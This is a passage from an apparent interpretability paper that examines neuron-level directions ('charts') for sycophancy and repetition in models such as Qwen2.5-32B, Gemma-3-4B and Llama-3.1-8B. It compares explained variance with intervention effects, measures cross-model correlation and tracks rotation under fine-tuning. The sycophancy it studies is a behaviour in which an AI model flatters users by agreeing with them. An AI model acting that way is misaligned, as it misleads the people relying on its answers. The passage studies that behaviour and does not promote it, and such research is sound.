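where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the behaviour, and Σ_w is the covariance within each group. This direction favours differences between the groups that are large relative to the variation within them. These checks are useful, but they are not fully independent of the chart, because the classifier had already used the labels to choose the neurons. A principal component of neurons selected for sycophancy is likely to have some connection with sycophancy.

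Results from individual models show why explained variance can't replace an intervention. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the first component explained 86% of the variance among the sycophancy neurons, but the estimated effect of intervening was only 0.02. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the first component explained 31% and the effect was 0.47. For repetition, amplifying the chart increased the behaviour in every model tested, which is stronger evidence than explained variance that the chart is involved in producing the behaviour.

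The charts also looked alike across models. The leading sycophancy coordinates of two models had an average correlation of 0.94 after alignment, compared with 0.37 for randomly chosen neurons. Part of this similarity comes from using the same labels. If each chart separated two equally common groups by three standard deviations, and the variation within the groups were unrelated between models, the labels alone would produce a correlation of 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69. Comparing the models separately on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers would show whether they share anything beyond the labels.

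Wang, Yang and colleagues also tracked the charts of Llama-3.1-8B during further training. Fine-tuning on example answers rotated the chart by an average of 25 degrees, and a method that trains on preferences between answers rotated it by about 8. A label found before fine-tuning may therefore refer to a direction that has since moved. But after fine-tuning on examples, the original chart still separated the two groups 81–97% as well as a newly fitted one, so the rotation did less damage than expected from the angles. Testing an old component on the new model's behaviour is thus more informative than measuring how far its direction has moved.
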